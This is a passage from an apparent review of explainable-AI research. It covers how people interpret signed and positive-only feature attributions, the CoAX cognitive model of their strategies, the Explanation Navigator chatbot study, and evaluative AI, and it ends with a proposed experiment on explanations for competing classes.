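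With signed attributions, all the students added up the bars on each side, often by eye, and chose the class with the larger total. With positive scores alone, they used several strategies. Some looked for earlier cases with similar values for the highest-scoring features. Some remembered which class each feature usually favoured and added up the scores using those directions. A few ignored the features' values and looked for patterns in the scores, such as one feature scoring higher than another. Some found the explanation confusing and went back to the few features they thought mattered in general.

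The researchers then ran an online experiment with 335 people, after excluding 165 who failed a comprehension check. The datasets covered wine quality, forest types and incomes, and the explanations came from LIME or SHAP, depending on the dataset. Details varied between datasets, but in general, people who saw signed attributions predicted the model's output significantly better than people who saw no explanation, and marginally better than people who saw only positive scores. People who had trained with either kind of explanation also predicted better than the no-explanation group after the explanations were removed, so they had learned something about the model.

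To infer which strategies these participants had used, Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote a computer model of each strategy. The models draw on a psychological theory in which people judge a new case by recalling similar old ones. Each recalled case has a weight of

e^(−αd) / √t

where d is its distance from the new case, t is the time since the person saw it, and α is how sharply the person distinguishes between cases. A case from four times as long ago therefore counts half as much. Cases that have faded too far drop out altogether. The researchers fitted the strategies to each person's answers and kept the one that fitted best.

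About 14% of participants seemed to answer at random. Among the rest, adding up the bars was the strategy that best fit the answers of everyone who could see signed attributions. Without the attributions, only 32% to 65% of those people, depending on the dataset, still added up the contributions they remembered, and the others relied on a few features. Among people who saw only positive scores, 37% to 39% added them up, which was also the most accurate strategy, and 22% to 35% apparently ignored them.

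These inferences are less secure for signed attributions than for the other conditions. CoAX matched people's individual answers more closely than three standard machine-learning models did. But for signed attributions, a small neural network did better than CoAX on a measure that penalises adjustable parameters (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

Users can add up the signed attribution bars and get the right answer without knowing why any feature counts for or against a class. High accuracy with signed attributions on the screen is therefore weak evidence of understanding. In simulations, simulated users with signed attributions were about as accurate after one training case as after 13. A test without explanations is better because users have to rely on what they have learned.

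The strategy also depends on the baseline. Shapley values add up to the difference between the score and its baseline, so their total does not show whether the score is above 50%. In Chromik and colleagues' loan data, the baseline risk of default was 32%. A request with a predicted risk of 40% would have a positive total, even though its predicted chance of repayment is 60%.

With three or more classes, the total for one class may not identify the prediction. The patient's Shapley values add up to 0.270 for flu and 0.033 for a cold. Both totals are positive because both probabilities rose from their baseline of one third. Someone who had learned the strategy on two-class problems and saw only the attribution for a cold would conclude that the model predicted a cold. Comparing the totals for all three diagnoses would give the right answer here, since all three have the same baseline.

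### Stating limits and adding a second explanation

One proposed remedy for over-interpretation is to pair explanations so that each corrects the likely misreadings of the other. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts heart attack risk. If an attribution shows cholesterol as the largest contributor, a patient may believe that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual might show that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction. Without the attribution, the patient might then think that these two factors had mattered most.

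The paper suggests judging a second explanation by how much it adds to the first:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Here H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first. Some overlap is desirable because people need it to connect the two. In practice, one would have to estimate these quantities from rough proxies, such as the length of an explanation or the number of new concepts in it. The paper did not test the idea on users.

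The interviews for *Explanation Navigator* suggest that a second explanation is not enough to correct a misreading of the first. Nine participants saw three explanations separately and then side by side. Together, the explanations contained the information needed to answer every question, but many participants kept using the one they found most intuitive. One had ranked the features from the curves, and took the fact that the SHAP values seemed to agree as confirmation that this was a valid way to read the curves. The participants then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Misreadings often persisted because the chatbot did not point out what was wrong with the original inference.

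Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it cannot, the chatbot explains why and provides another explanation that can. They tested this system, the Explanation Navigator, with 316 people online. A second group used a version that explained the limits but provided no alternative, and a third group had only the explanation with a short note. Half of each group saw SHAP values and half saw the curves.

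Participants practised on two applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Group | SHAP, answerable | SHAP, unanswerable | Curves, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
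| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits stated | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits stated and second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped, and adding a second explanation helped significantly more on the unanswerable questions. People's accuracy also rose on the answerable questions. This suggests that the chatbots had not simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered their accuracy on those questions.

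Some of the gain may come from extra practice, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. No online group received a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that people need both comes partly from the nine interviews. People who used the full system still gave wrong answers to more than a third of the unanswerable questions minutes later.

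People whose chatbot stated limits without offering anything more rated the SHAP explanation as less detailed than people who had seen it with no chatbot. The warning may have drawn their attention to missing information they still wanted. According to an automatic classification, 77.5% of the questions people put to the chatbots went beyond the explanation on the screen. For SHAP, the most common questions of this kind were about what the applicant should change.

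### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed another remedy, called evaluative AI, in which a system gives people evidence for and against the options they are considering, without necessarily recommending one. For example, a doctor who suspects a cold could ask for evidence for and against that diagnosis. Miller was concerned that a recommendation with a justification gives people little reason to think through the alternatives.

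Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2024, based on the weight of evidence, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had used to rule out classes in steps. Participants made more accurate decisions with this version than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and they relied less on the AI. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to rely on the AI too little.

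The comparison with an explanation alone comes close to testing the value of evidence about competing options. But the new approach also changed the task by having people test their own hypotheses. The main outcome was decision quality, which can improve even if an explanation misdescribes the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed.

None of the experiments in this section isolates how showing competing classes affects people's understanding of a classifier. Baer, Chromik, Bin Rawshan and their colleagues all used two classes, where evidence against one class is evidence for the other. The CoAX comparison between signed and positive-only scores is therefore a limited test of showing evidence for the competing class. The results slightly favoured signed scores, but these also let people work out the answer by adding them up.

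Xie and colleagues' heatmap-matching study involved several classes but required no predictions. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' test with practitioners also involved several classes, but it had no comparison group.

A direct test would need a classifier with at least three plausible classes for each input. One group would see the attribution for the predicted class, and a second would also see attributions for the competing classes, computed by the same method. Both groups would estimate the runner-up's probability and name the features that separated it from the predicted class. A third group would get explanations as long as the second group's but without the competing classes, to check that any benefit did not come only from having more to read.
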